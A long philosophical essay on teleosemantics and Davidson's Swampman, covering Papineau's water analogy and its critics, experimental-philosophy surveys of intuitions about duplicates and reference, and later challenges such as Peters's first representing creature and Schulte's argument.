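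Teleosemanticists often recommend their theory because it explains how a thought can be wrong, and why someone who mistakes blowing paper for a cat is thinking "cat" and not "cat or paper". Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson replied that biology describes only facts and cannot tell anyone how they ought to think, and that ordinary people work out what others are thinking without knowing any biology or the relevant history. Papineau conceded both points, perhaps too readily. People could identify gold long before anyone knew what makes something gold, and likewise, being able to tell what others think doesn't explain what makes those judgments correct. Having conceded, Papineau needed another reason to think that history matters.

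Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, lists Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson among critics who also object that nobody knows the relevant histories, so nobody could know what thoughts are about. The comparison with water answers this objection fairly well. People recognised water by its look and taste for thousands of years without knowing its composition, and they could similarly recognise beliefs by their role without knowing their histories.

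### An implant that nobody designed

The objection about caring is harder to answer. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson imagined future surgeons who replace faulty brain parts with silicon implants in people who can no longer form certain beliefs. A patient who wakes up wants to know whether she can form those beliefs again. It would be absurd for her to complain that a perfectly working implant has the wrong history of natural selection.

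A teleosemanticist can reply that the implant has a suitable history indirectly, because a technician designed it to do a certain job and the technician's own beliefs and desires have histories of selection. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson therefore changed the example. In Papineau's simplified version, passing molecules happen to come together in the laboratory overnight and form a perfect replica of the implant, which the surgeon then uses by mistake. The patient recovers just as well, and it would still be absurd for her to complain if she found out.

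This is in some ways a better case than Swampman. The patient grew up, learned to speak and has ancestors, so nobody can blame the reaction on the strangeness of a man without a past. But her ordinary past also makes the case easier for a teleosemanticist to answer. Dretske and others think that learning can create functions, so the implant, though made by chance, might acquire one as soon as the patient's brain starts to keep the responses that work. On that view, the case tests the theory only for a short time after the operation. The point about caring still holds, though, because the patient would not think it mattered whether that time had passed.

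### Is it all right to eat swamp people?

Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, a graduate student at King's College London, asked Papineau a cruder question. If Swampman has no thoughts, wouldn't it be all right to kill and eat him? Papineau was sure it would be wrong. He had been comfortable letting a theory overrule an intuition in the abstract, but not when that meant accepting that someone could kill and eat Swampman.

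Papineau first tried to answer the objection by appealing to consciousness. Even if Swampman has no beliefs or desires, he might still have feelings, and that could be reason enough not to kill him. Sundt-Ohlsen pointed out that most people do not accept this principle for animals. Cows and pigs are presumably conscious, yet most non-vegetarians think it permissible to kill them quickly and painlessly. On this ordinary view, killing is clearly wrong because the victim makes plans, forms relationships and has projects. All of these require representations, so teleosemantics seemed to put Swampman in the same class as cows.

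The argument is slightly weaker than it looks, because the judgement that killing Swampman is wrong does not establish that he has thoughts. A vegetarian may find Papineau's appeal to consciousness a good enough reason not to eat him. Anyone else could refuse out of caution, since it would be reckless to kill someone because of a disputed theory of content. As with the implant, the judgement does suggest that when something important is at stake, people go by what a creature can do rather than by its ancestry.

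### Roles and realisers

Papineau's answer was that people care about roles and not about realisers. His argument goes like this:

1. The folk concepts of belief and desire fix certain roles.
2. Science has to find out which states play those roles in the actual world. Teleosemantics says that they are states with selected functions.
3. Moral and practical concern follows the role. In the actual world nobody has to choose between role and realiser, because they always come together.
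4. In an imagined world where they come apart, people would still care about the role. That is why they would not eat Swampman and would not object to the chance-made implant.
5. Step 2 concerns only the actual world, so the fact that something else could play the role elsewhere is no evidence against it.

He supported this with a parallel. A traveller dying of thirst in an alien desert comes to a pool of clear, drinkable liquid, which is Putnam's XYZ and not H2O. She had prayed for water and would hardly refuse the liquid because of its chemistry. Nobody would take this as a reason to doubt that water is H2O. Chemists said that H2O is what looks like water, tastes like it and quenches thirst here, not that nothing else possibly could.

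Papineau accepts that intuitions about imagined cases are good evidence of which role a folk concept involves. The traveller's relief shows that the everyday idea of water includes being drinkable but not being H2O. Readers' willingness to credit Swampman with beliefs likewise shows that the everyday idea of belief does not include a history of selection. But on Papineau's account, such intuitions are no evidence of what plays the role, meaning what underlies the things the concept applies to. That is a fact about the actual world, and finding it out takes investigation.

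Unlike Davidson and Millikan, Papineau can allow that Swampman has beliefs, and therefore that a state could have content without a history, and still deny that teleosemantics is false, because his version of the theory does not require content to have a history in every possible world.

Papineau's account of this role is hard to reconcile with what he says later in the same article, however. To explain the intuition away, he needs the role to be free of history. But when he explains why history is worth studying, he suggests that everyday psychology already sorts mental states by what they are designed to do. He thinks it plausible that people regard beliefs as in some sense designed to track the facts, even though they cannot explain what this design amounts to. Nothing designed Swampman, so if design is part of the everyday role, his states do not play it, and people ought to be reluctant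 to say that he has beliefs. Perhaps they credit him with beliefs because he looks designed, which is how Neander explained people's readiness to find functions in Boorse's accidental animals. In that case the intuition rests on a mistake about him and is poor evidence even about the concept of belief.

### Three readings of "belief"

Papineau does not say whether Swampman has beliefs, because he thinks the answer depends on how English speakers use the word "belief". He distinguishes three possibilities, using "water" as an example. The best known comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who held that "water" is a rigid designator, a word that refers to the same stuff even when people talk about imaginary worlds.

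| Reading | What the word refers to | XYZ, in a world where it plays the role of water | Swampman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | Whatever plays the role in the actual world | Is not water | Has states that play the role of beliefs, but no beliefs |
| Flaccid | Whatever plays the role in the world under discussion | Is water | Has beliefs, because in his world states without a history play the role |
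| Role | The role itself | Is water | Has beliefs, because his states play the role |

If "belief" is rigid, Millikan was right that Swampman believes nothing, but this means only that speakers reserve the word for the kind of state found in actual people. They could still care about Swampman just as much. Papineau thought his argument went more smoothly if "belief" is not rigid, because teleosemanticists would then not have to say anything odd about swamp people, but he did not think much depended on the choice. Chemists, similarly, could discover that H2O plays the role of water in the actual world without first settling whether "water" is rigid.

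The flaccid reading has an awkward consequence. Papineau writes mainly about whole worlds of swamp people, but Davidson's story has only one, living among billions of people with ordinary histories. If selected states play the belief role almost everywhere in that world, the word "belief" might refer to those states there too, and Swampman would have no beliefs. He would acquire some if enough other swamp people appeared. Whether a man believes his house is nearby would then depend on how many people share his origins, which is hard to accept. On the role reading, whether he has beliefs depends only on what his own states do, so the problem does not arise. But if "belief" refers to the role, teleosemantics becomes an account of what underlies belief in the actual world rather than of what belief is.

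A teleosemanticist might therefore prefer the rigid reading and try to make it easier to accept. *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, a conference paper, calls Papineau's comparison with water fundamentally correct but in need of support. It begins with an informal survey of its author's naturalist colleagues, who still found Swampman the main obstacle to accepting teleosemantics. It then explains how Swampman could get around so well without any real content in his head.

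Davidson's brain contains an accurate model of his house, built through his dealings with that house. Swampman's brain has the same structure, but it fits the house only by luck. He can still use it to find the door, just as a hiker who picked up a stone of the right shape could use it to work out the layout of the rooms. Observers can then assign contents to his states for convenience, and their predictions will come true. He differs from Davidson when a structure fits several things equally well. If one of Davidson's concepts fits both elms and beeches, it is about whichever trees shaped it, whereas nothing determines this for Swampman. This is a reasonable account of how someone could act as if he had beliefs without having them, but much of it relies on one theory of how the cerebral cortex learns.

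### If swamp people were common

All of this holds only as long as swamp people are imaginary. Papineau admits that he had not always been clear about the difference between actual and imaginary cases, but in 2001 he insists on it. An actual creature whose states played the belief role without a history of selection would count against teleosemantics in a way that no imaginary creature could.

Papineau's example is heavy water, in which deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, replaces ordinary hydrogen. He treats it as an actual liquid that plays the role of water without being H2O. Since it is rare, he thinks a chemist might reasonably say that people used to call it water by mistake. But here the chemist really would be overruling what people say, and would have to show that doing so makes the theory simpler or more unified. If there were many such exceptions, and no good reason to set them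 aside, we should conclude that water is not H2O. In the same way, a theorist might explain away a few actual swamp people. If there were plenty of them, teleosemantics would be false, because the belief role would never have picked out states with a history of selection.

This condition is the most valuable part of the argument. It means that evidence could refute teleosemantics, as should be true of any scientific reduction. It also stops theorists from using the argument to dismiss every strange case, because they have to check which cases exist and keep checking as people build new things. In 2001, hardly anyone had reason to ask whether language models were among the actual cases that Papineau allowed for.

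Papineau does not say how many exceptions would be too many, and heavy water doesn't help much in deciding. Most chemists would call it a variety of water, since deuterium is a variety of hydrogen, so it hardly shows how a theory should treat a real exception. *Water is not H2O* raises a wider doubt about the comparison by questioning whether what people ordinarily call water corresponds neatly to any chemical kind. If even "water" does not, "belief" could turn out to cover a mixed collection of states, some with the right history and some without. Papineau's assumption that a single interesting kind of state plays the role would then be false, though his distinction between actual and merely possible cases would still hold.

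If exactly one Swampman turned up, a teleosemanticist could treat him as a rare exception and deny that he has beliefs. By Papineau's own principle, it would still be wrong to eat him, because his states play the role and concern depends on that role. The principle therefore answers the student's question for actual creatures as well as imaginary ones, without relying on teleosemantics. Anyone deciding how to treat an unfamiliar being would do better to find out what its states do than where they came from.

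### A Pyrrhic victory?

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson (2002), in *A Pyrrhic Victory for Teleonomy*, replied that Papineau had saved the theory by turning it into one of its rivals, analytical functionalism. On this view, the meaning of a word like "belief" specifies a causal role, and the word refers to whatever inner state plays that role. Functionalists, too, can leave it open whether the word is rigid or flaccid. Papineau could insist that the states playing the role are the states they are partly because of their history. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson thought this debatable, and said that even if he was right, the result would be another variety of functionalism.

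Papineau's reply largely succeeds, but a functionalist can accept every step of his argument, and can certainly accept that human brain states are products of evolution and learning. Millikan's theory was controversial in 1984 because she claimed that history makes a state a representation, so that an identical state without the history would not be one. The core of Papineau's 2001 theory does not include that claim, which is partly why Swampman no longer threatens it.

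Papineau anticipated part of this, and in the last section of his article he asks why anyone should care whether a state has a history of selection. We have good reason to care whether a liquid is H2O, because knowing this connects it with the laws of physics and so explains how it behaves. But we learn nothing about what a heart is made of or how it pumps from the fact that its ancestors survived because they pumped blood. Papineau's later chapter *Teleosemantics* (2016) presents the opponents' worry that if a true belief about where the lobsters are explains a good catch, the explanation seems to depend on how the fisherman's mind works now, whatever its past.

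In 2001 Papineau answered with an analogy. Suppose someone uses an old bicycle as a spinning wheel. A person who knew everything about what it can do now would learn nothing more about that from its history. But a person who knew only that it was of some use for spinning cotton would learn a great deal from hearing that it was built as a bicycle, including why it spins cotton so badly. Papineau thinks our knowledge of minds is more like the second person's.

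That is a good reason to study history, but functionalists can study it too. In the analogy, the past provides clues about present powers, and Papineau allows that someone who knew those powers completely might not need the clues. If so, history does not seem to be part of what makes a state a belief.

Papineau's better reason concerns thoughts whose content is obscure. In everyday psychology we assume that beliefs and desires have purposes but have no account of what fixes them, so it is little help when a state's purpose is unclear. A history of selection could settle what the purpose is. A teleosemanticist and a functionalist might well disagree, then, about an actual animal, such as a frog that has just seen something small and dark go past. So Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson would be going too far if they meant that there is no difference between the two theories.

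Still, on the water model, history can decide only what the everyday role leaves undecided. Suppose a state counts as the belief that it is raining because of its role, but its history suggests that it is about something else. Then a history of tracking rain is not what plays that role, and the proposed reduction fails for that belief. History can then settle unclear cases, which is useful but much less than Millikan had claimed for it. To defend the larger claim, a teleosemanticist would have to show that history explains the role itself, as H2O explains why water boils and freezes as it does. Two decades later, philosophers were still arguing about whether it does.

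## What surveys show about these intuitions, from 2004

Papineau's 2001 reply relied on readers being willing to credit Swampman with beliefs. He was probably right about the readers he knew, but he had no data on anyone else. Until the early 2000s, hardly any philosopher had checked how people outside the profession respond to imaginary cases. Researchers who check this call their work experimental philosophy. Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen's *Experimental Philosophy* describes the field's most prominent theme as the study of intuitions, usually through the judgements of laypeople. A typical study gives people a short story and asks them to choose between two answers.

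### Gödel and Schmidt

The study that started the argument was about names, but the question behind it, whether reference depends on a matching description or on history, is close to the one about Swampman. On descriptivist theories, a name refers to whoever fits the description speakers associate with it. On Kripke's causal-historical theory, a name refers to the person who first received it, and later speakers inherit that reference by picking the name up from one another.

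Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2004), in *Semantics, cross-cultural style*, tested a story that Kripke used against descriptivism. In the story, John learned in college that Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and he knows nothing else about him. But a man called Schmidt actually did the work, and Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. When John uses the name "Gödel", is he talking about the person who really made the discovery or the person who stole it? Kripke thought John was clearly not talking about Schmidt, and nearly all philosophers agreed, including most of Kripke's opponents.

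The participants were 31 Western students at Rutgers University in New Jersey and 41 Chinese students at the University of Hong Kong, and all of them read the stories in English. Psychologists had found that East Asians rely more on similarity when they classify things and Westerners more on causes, so Machery and colleagues expected the Rutgers students to agree with Kripke more often. Each student judged two stories of this type and scored a point for each causal-historical answer. The Rutgers students averaged 1.13 out of 2 and the Hong Kong students 0.63. The two groups gave similar answers on a second pair of stories, in which the familiar description of a person fits nobody.

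Most of the debate that followed was about the gap between the groups, but the American average is at least as interesting. Students at an American university gave the supposedly obvious answer only a little more than half the time.

Critics thought the question's wording might explain the results. A speaker can mean to talk about one person while using a name that refers to another. If John wants to praise whoever discovered the theorem, he is in a sense talking about Schmidt, even if his word "Gödel" refers to Gödel. Justin Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood added in 2011 that the question doesn't make clear whether to take John's point of view or that of the narrator, who knows about the theft. Machery and colleagues had already allowed that the two groups might have understood the question differently.

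Thirteen studies, with 4,691 participants in total, point to a real but modest cultural difference. On close repetitions of the Gödel story, Westerners gave Kripke's causal-historical answer about 55% of the time and East Asians about 36%. Other stories showed no clear difference. When researchers asked explicitly for the narrator's point of view, both groups moved towards Kripke's answer and the gap narrowed, though only six versions of the test used that wording. Results also vary between studies in ways that differences in design do not consistently explain. A new study of Westerners could plausibly find Kripke's answer anywhere from 35% to 77% of the time.

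Devitt and Porot (2018), in *The Reference of Proper Names*, concluded instead that experimenters should look at how people use names rather than what they say about them. Their tasks led participants to produce names themselves, and the results counted decisively against the classical description theories. So people may use names in a way that fits one theory while endorsing another on a questionnaire. The same could easily happen with Swampman. Someone who ticks a box to say that Swampman has no beliefs may remark a minute later that Swampman is heading for the wrong house because he thinks it is his.

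### A liquid that is and isn't water

Putnam's verdict that the liquid on Twin Earth is not water has influenced theories of mental content more than Kripke's story has. Tobia, Newman and Knobe, in *Water is and is not H2O*, report four studies suggesting that ordinary people do not share his verdict. Participants seemed to have two criteria for belonging to a category, one based on how a thing looks and behaves and the other on its underlying nature, and these gave opposite answers about the Twin Earth liquid. Jussi Haukioja, Mons Nyquist and Jussi Jylkkä similarly found in three experiments, described in *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019), that speakers treat both appearance and underlying nature as central when they decide what to call something.

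This finding causes trouble for anyone who argues about Swampman by analogy with water. Papineau assumed that English speakers use "water" in only one of the ways he listed. If Tobia and colleagues are right, the same speaker uses it in two ways, and can say without confusion that XYZ is water in one sense but not in another. "Belief" might work like this too. Swampman would then have beliefs in the sense that depends on what his states do, but perhaps not in the sense that depends on what normally underlies such states. Nobody has shown that "belief" works this way, and it doesn't name a substance as "water" does, so the parallel is only a suggestion.

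### Copies of people and hamsters

No published survey appears to have asked people about Swampman himself. The nearest evidence concerns duplicates that imaginary scientists build on purpose.

Sytsma and Snater, in *Supplemental Materials for "Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will"*, recruited participants from over 100 countries by advertising a free personality test. Nine in ten had no training in philosophy. One group of 404 people imagined scientists scanning their bodies and building an exact copy, molecule by molecule. Another group of 482 imagined an android that looks just like them but has, instead of a brain, a computer running a perfect simulation of theirs. Both groups rated 25 statements about the duplicate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 7 (agree strongly), with 4 as neutral.

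| The duplicate would... | Physical copy | Android |
|---|---|---|
| think | 5.21 | 5.05 |
| understand English | 5.46 | 5.81 |
| give meaningful replies in English | 5.14 | 5.39 |
| feel pain when injured | 4.88 | 4.25 |
| have memories of past events | 4.39 | 4.78 |

On average, people leaned towards saying that both duplicates would think and understand, and whether the duplicate ran on cells or on a computer made little difference. After correction for the number of comparisons, the groups differed reliably only on whether the duplicate would feel pain, be alive and deserve human rights. But the average leanings were mild, and individual answers varied a lot, by around two points on a seven-point scale.

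The physical copy's lowest rating of all 25 was for memories of past events. This fits Davidson's view that Swampman has no memories, but it is weak evidence that people think memory needs a history, because the android, which has no more of a past than the copy, scored slightly higher on memory. The story's wording may also have affected the ratings, since the physical version included a warning that if people have a non-physical soul or mind, the scientists could not copy it.

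A more basic reason these numbers cannot settle the dispute over teleosemantics is that the duplicates have a kind of history. Scientists copied them from someone who had grown up in the usual way, and on Millikan's view copying is one of the things that unite the members of a real kind. A teleosemanticist could therefore accept that the copy understands English but deny that Swampman does.

In other studies, people were less inclined to think that a copy would share the original's mental states. Forstmann and Burgmer (2015), in *Adults are intuitive mind-body dualists*, told 98 adults about a machine that scans any object and rebuilds it perfectly from basic chemicals. In the story, scientists use it to copy a laboratory hamster called Jimmy, who has a limp, a scar and flu. Jimmy also fears a cruel intern, responds to his name and vividly remembers his sister. Participants rated how far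 each of twelve such attributes applied to the copy. The physical attributes averaged 5.77 out of 7 and the mental ones 3.91, which is almost exactly "undecided". There was no such gap for the original hamster.

In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind*, Bruce Hood and colleagues showed five- and six-year-olds a machine that appeared to duplicate a live hamster. The children thought the second hamster was more likely to share the first one's physical features than its memories. They also thought the hamster's memories were less likely to be copied than events stored in a digital camera.

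People accept that a copied human would understand English but doubt that a copied hamster fears the intern. Perhaps they find it easier to grant a copy general abilities than thoughts about particular individuals. That can't be the whole explanation, because people have to learn English, and the two studies also differ in species, sample and phrasing. Still, if people do draw this distinction, it would matter for theories of content, which need to explain what a given thought is about as well as whether a creature can think.

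Forstmann and Burgmer think most adults are intuitive dualists, who see the mind as separate from the body and so expect a machine that copies only bodies to leave part of the mind behind. In later experiments, the gap between physical and mental attributes grew when participants did a second task at the same time or when the experimenters encouraged intuitive thinking. It shrank when the machine rebuilt the animal from its original molecules. Forstmann and Burgmer take this last result as evidence of belief in a hidden essence. It could also support the view that history matters, since a hamster rebuilt from its own parts is arguably the same hamster, with the same past. The experiments do not show which reading is right, and someone like Davidson, who was not a dualist, would also deny that a copy "vividly remembers his sister".

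Evidence from other scenarios favours the dualist explanation. Berent (2023), in *The "Hard Problem of Consciousness" Arises from Human Psychology*, reviews findings that people think knowledge and beliefs are among the traits least likely to appear in a replica of a person's body. Asked about the afterlife, people think psychological traits, especially knowledge and beliefs, are the most likely to survive. This switch would be expected if people saw thoughts as only loosely attached to bodies, but not if their answers came from a view about learning or selection. The tendency is not universal. Northeastern University's *Research shows idea that mind and body are separate is natural* (2022) describes an experiment by Berent in which autistic participants were more inclined than others to think that a person's thoughts would transfer to a replica.

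This gives little support to either side of the philosophical dispute, because Davidson, Millikan and their naturalist critics all reject souls. If a reader feels that Swampman has no thoughts because lightning could not make a soul, that feeling doesn't support the claim that thoughts need a history.

The wording of Davidson's story might also affect people's intuitions. In *Zombie Intuitions*, Fischer and Sytsma consider how readers automatically fill in details from a word's usual associations, even when the context rules those details out. They ask whether the word "zombie" helps produce the intuitions behind a well-known argument against materialism. "Swampman" sounds like a monster from a film. Davidson also calls the replica "it" and writes that it seems to recognise his friends, which hints that it doesn't. A version about "Donald" without these hints would be easy to test, but no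 one has reported testing one.

### Philosophers, rooms and robots

Specialists may have steadier reactions. For *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers collected the opinions of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions, though not everyone answered every question. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 67% favored the view that Searle's Chinese Room does not understand, and 18% favored the view that it does. That is an unusually clear majority for philosophy, and the Chinese Room is the case closest to a computer program that converses.

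Agreement was weaker on content. Externalism, the view that what a person's thoughts are about depends partly on things outside the person, had 58% support, against 26% for internalism, so most respondents accept the general lesson of Twin Earth. But when respondents were asked what makes a thought about something, no answer came near a majority. Causal or teleological theories, the group that includes Millikan's, were the most popular answer, chosen by 35% of the 717 respondents, while 29% chose "other".

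These figures record settled opinions, so they can't show whether a philosopher who says that the Chinese Room doesn't understand is reacting to the story or drawing a conclusion from a theory of mind. On a question about methods, 49% of respondents regarded intuition-based philosophy as useful or important, while 29% leaned against it.

Questions about real machines are no easier to interpret. In the same survey, 3% of philosophers thought that some current AI systems were conscious, whereas 39% thought that some future ones would be, so answers depend heavily on which machines a respondent has in mind. The survey took place in 2020, when few people had talked to a language model, and it asked about consciousness, which is different from having states with content. Thellman et al. (2026), writing about robots, note that people tend to deny that robots have minds when researchers ask them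 outright. They complain that the usual yes-or-no questions leave no room for undecided people and often fail to specify whether they are about today's robots or robots in principle.

In contrast to those denials, most people said that Sytsma and Snater's android would understand English. A perfect simulation of one's own brain is admittedly much more impressive than any robot on sale. Still, the surveys found no single intuition about whether computers can understand things.

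### Machery's case for suspending judgement

Machery turned these worries into a general argument in his 2017 book *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Philosophers' favourite cases are unusual. They also pull apart features that go together in everyday life, and they contain vivid details that have nothing to do with the point at issue.
2. Features like these make people's judgements unreliable. Experiments in which answers vary with culture, or with the order in which people read the stories, are a sign of it.
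3. Other cases with the same features are likely to produce unreliable judgements too, even if nobody has tested them.
4. Philosophers should therefore suspend judgement about such cases.

Swampman has all the features in step 1. The case is extremely unusual, he has a person's brain without a person's past, and his story includes lightning, a dead tree and friends who suspect nothing. Unlike Dennett's complaint, Machery's would apply even if the question about Swampman's beliefs had a good answer, because people would be bad at finding it.

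Step 2 needs more support than the surveys provide. As more data came in, many intuitions turned out to be fairly stable across demographic groups and ways of presenting a case. Knobe has emphasised this stability, while Stich and Machery dispute his account of the evidence. Neither side can conclude much from its favourite examples, since the Gödel results show a difference between cultures for one story but not for another. Strangeness alone probably doesn't make intuitions about a case unreliable either, since people would readily call a seven-legged dog a dog even though they have never met one.

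Stable judgements can still be inaccurate. If people everywhere tend to think that copying a body doesn't copy the mind, their answers about duplicates will be consistent but will reflect a view of the mind that most naturalists think is false. This is a more specific and better reason than Machery's for distrusting quick reactions to Swampman, because it identifies a source of error that researchers have found in very similar cases.

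### Arguments and ordinary judgement

One reply is that surveys of intuition are irrelevant to philosophers' arguments because philosophers don't use intuitions as evidence. Herman Cappelen argued this in *Philosophy Without Intuitions* (2012), and Max Deutsch had made a related case about Kripke in 2009. On their view, a philosopher who tells a story normally gives reasons for the verdict, and readers should judge those reasons. Kripke, for example, supported his invented story about Gödel with a real case. Many people know Giuseppe Peano only as the inventor of the standard axioms of arithmetic, which Richard Dedekind had found earlier. It would be odd to conclude that these people are talking about Dedekind whenever they say "Peano".

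The debate is still active. In October, Bauer (2026) posted a call for papers that describes the opposite view, that intuitions play a fundamental role as evidence, as the accepted one.

Cappelen and Deutsch's description fits philosophers who deny that Swampman has thoughts, since Davidson and Millikan both argued for their verdicts. It fits the other side less well, because critics who use Swampman as a counterexample often treat it as obvious that he has beliefs. If philosophers should judge cases by the reasons for each verdict, these critics need a reason that doesn't already assume their own theory. Antony's story about the doctor is more promising, but her argument also relies on the reader agreeing that the doctor is right to treat the replica as a patient. It is hard to see how further arguments could replace every such judgement.

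Kauppinen, in *The Rise and Fall of Experimental Philosophy*, makes a different objection to the surveys. He argues that when philosophers say what "we" would call knowledge or belief, they mean what competent and careful speakers would say in good conditions, before adopting a theory, and are not predicting what people will first tick on a form. This is fair, and it would explain away some of the noise in the Gödel results. However, it's hard to say who the careful speakers are. Professional philosophers are the obvious candidates, but most of them adopted a theory long ago, and they also disagree with one another.

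Timothy Williamson gave the most direct answer to general scepticism in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007). He holds that judging an imagined case takes no special faculty of intuition, because people constantly consider what would have happened if things had been different. A driver who brakes late can tell that she would have hit the cyclist if the road had been wet, and in doing so she applies the concept of hitting someone to an event that never happened. Philosophers use the same method on stranger cases, so if it is worthless in philosophy, it is hard to see why anyone should trust it in everyday life.

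Williamson is right that distrusting every judgement about imagined cases would rule out sound ones too. But the driver judges her case well because she has spent years learning how cars behave on wet roads, and people have had no such practice with replicas made by lightning. Their experience does help them predict what Swampman would do, and events could correct a bad prediction, but not a mistaken judgement about whether he *believes* anything. Ordinary skill at prediction therefore gives little assurance that people have that judgement right.

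### What a split vote means

Agreement about a case doesn't prove that the shared answer is right. For centuries, almost everyone agreed that heavy things fall faster than light ones. Disagreement also doesn't show that there is no right answer, or that the people who disagree have different concepts. Knobe argues in *Conflicting Intuitions* that much of the division in surveys lies within individuals, who feel drawn to both answers and have to choose one.

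Knobe and Ivar Hannikainen presented further evidence in an April 2026 talk, whose abstract Bauer published. Across fifteen thought experiments, they asked people whether they felt conflicted, and in a second study they tracked people's mouse movements as they chose. The more popular an answer was, the more likely those who rejected it were to feel drawn to it. One would expect this if most people shared the same competing inclinations and differed mainly in which one was stronger.

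A divided response of that kind can reveal something about a concept, as the Twin Earth studies seem to have revealed two criteria for being water, but it may also come from a bias. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* tests whether inconsistent answers about a person's survival through some change reflect bias or sensitivity to something real. For Swampman, the most useful study would describe the same duplicate to everyone, tell some people that lightning made it and others that scientists copied it from a man, and ask about particular beliefs, such as where it thinks its house is. If both groups answered alike, Papineau would have good evidence that the everyday concept of belief does not depend on a creature's history. If people were markedly less willing to attribute these beliefs to the lightning-made duplicate, history would matter to the everyday concept, and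 he would have to give up his explanation of why readers sympathise with Swampman.

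## Is representation like water? 2014 to 2022

In 2001 Papineau set Swampman aside by comparing belief to water. The comparison works only if creatures like Swampman don't exist and a history of selection plays the same role for belief as H2O does for water. Critics challenged both assumptions between 2014 and 2021, and Papineau ended up defending a rather different theory.

### The first creature with a representation

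Papineau had admitted that plenty of actual swamp creatures would refute teleosemantics. Evolution has already supplied them, according to Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*. Humans have representations and descend from creatures that had none, so some creature must have been the first to have one. Peters calls this creature C1 and tells its story roughly as follows:

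1. A random mutation gives C1 an inner state, R, that none of its ancestors had.
2. R happens to occur when a certain thing is nearby, and it makes C1 respond in a way that helps it survive. The thing could be a snake, for instance, and the response could be to run away.
3. C1 therefore lives longer and has many offspring. They inherit R and react to snakes exactly as C1 does.
4. The offspring have R because of what it did for their parent. On the selection-based theory R now has a function, and in the offspring it represents snakes.
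5. C1 has R only because of the mutation, so in C1 it represents nothing.

As far as this one state goes, C1 is in the same position as Swampman. It behaves just like creatures that represent snakes, but teleosemanticists have to say it doesn't represent them. Unlike Swampman, C1 has ancestors and is not a molecule-for-molecule copy of anything. Peters thinks neither difference matters, because the dispute is only about R, which has the same causes and effects in parent and offspring.

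Graham Macdonald had raised a related problem in 1989. If R represents nothing in C1, then representing snakes can't be what kept C1 alive. Selection must have preserved a state that represented nothing, and it is hard to see how merely preserving a state could turn it into a representation. A teleosemanticist might reply that a clock can become an heirloom in a similar way, when a family hands it down, even though its first owner kept it only to tell the time. But becoming an heirloom doesn't make the clock keep better time. If becoming a representation makes as little difference to what R does, a scientist may wonder why it matters whether R is one.

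The case escapes Dennett's complaint about fantasy, because mutations happen all the time and C1 breaks no law of nature. One might object that new traits develop gradually, so that no creature was ever the first to have a representation, just as no single lost hair makes a man bald. Peters replies that even a gradual process must produce a first representation, though it may have barely differed from the state before it. That doesn't follow if "representation" has borderline cases, as "bald" does. A teleosemanticist could then say that R gradually comes to represent snakes as its history of selection gets longer.

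However, C1 prompts little intuition, since few readers have any feeling about whether a new reflex in some ancient worm was about anything, whereas some feel sure that Swampman has beliefs because he greets his friends and writes philosophy. Papineau's condition also concerned actual things that people already apply the word to, as he thought they do with "water" and heavy water, and nobody has ever credited C1 with a belief.

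Peters adds that C1 is not a lone exception, because every type of representation must have had a first owner. This probably overcounts the exceptions, since teleosemanticists allow a new state to get its function from an older mechanism that produces it. The first person to think about telephones presumably used a much older capacity for forming concepts. Only a mutation that creates a new capacity produces a case like C1, and each such capacity that spreads has one founder and an enormous number of inheritors. Papineau had said that a theorist could overrule a few exceptions to keep a theory simpler, and these founders look like reasonable candidates.

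Peters's case is a bigger problem for the combination of views held by Dretske and Michael Tye, who explained representation by selection and held that a conscious experience is a representation that meets certain further conditions. On their view, C1's offspring might feel pain in a situation where C1, behaving identically, feels nothing. Consciousness would then seem to make no difference to what animals do.

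Tye once suggested that a creature without a past could have representations if its inner states help it flourish where it lives. Peters replies with a variation in which C1 runs away from harmless slithery animals. This wastes energy, so on Tye's proposal C1 does not represent them. Later the animals catch a disease that would kill C1. Running away is now useful, so C1 begins to represent the animals and may become conscious of them, although nothing about C1 or its behaviour has changed. This is hard to believe, but it is a problem only for people who tie consciousness this closely to content.

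### The liquid that covers 71% of the earth

Peter Schulte argued against the comparison in a 2020 article, "Why Mental Content Is Not Like Water". As Papineau (2022) presents the argument in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, Schulte grants that every actual state that plays the role of a representation also has a history of selection. But two descriptions can pick out the same thing without either revealing its nature. For example, water is the liquid that covers 71% of the earth. People had to discover this by exploring and measuring, much as they had to discover that water is H2O, but nobody thinks that covering 71% of the earth makes something water.

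According to Schulte, the difference is that H2O explains the features by which people recognise water. For example, water is liquid at room temperature because H2O molecules attract one another strongly enough to stay together but weakly enough to slide past each other. The area of the oceans doesn't explain any such feature. So a reduction has to find a property that both always accompanies the thing in question and explains its familiar features.

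Teleosemantics appears to fail this test. People recognise the belief that it is raining by its effects, such as making someone reach for an umbrella, and it has those effects because of how the person's brain works now. Past selection may explain how she came to have such a brain, but that is a separate question. Similarly, some water came from burning hydrogen and some fell as snow, but chemists do not count this history as part of what water is.

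Swampman's states have no history, yet they have all the effects that Davidson's states have, so something other than history must explain those effects in both men. This argument assumes only that Swampman would behave as Davidson does and that matching effects in matching bodies have the same explanation. It is considerably harder to dismiss than the original objection because a reader can accept it without having an opinion on whether Swampman has beliefs.

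Schulte did not want to abandon teleosemantics. He suggested that the everyday concept of belief has a further element, which is that a person who judges truly meets a standard and one who judges falsely falls short of it. Selection could then explain the standard, even though it does not explain the behaviour. Papineau has some sympathy with this but thinks it fails, because there are three things the standard might be:

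- It might be a real obligation, so that people ought to believe what is true. But the fact that evolution shaped something for a purpose does not show that anyone ought to use it that way. Human knuckles may have evolved for hitting people.
- It might be a mere convention, like the rule against wearing socks with sandals. But theories without history also distinguish true beliefs from false ones, so they can supply a standard of this sort just as easily.
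- It might come from design, as when someone is supposed to hold a tennis racquet by the handle. Selection would explain this well, but opponents of teleosemantics deny that the everyday concept of belief includes any idea of design.

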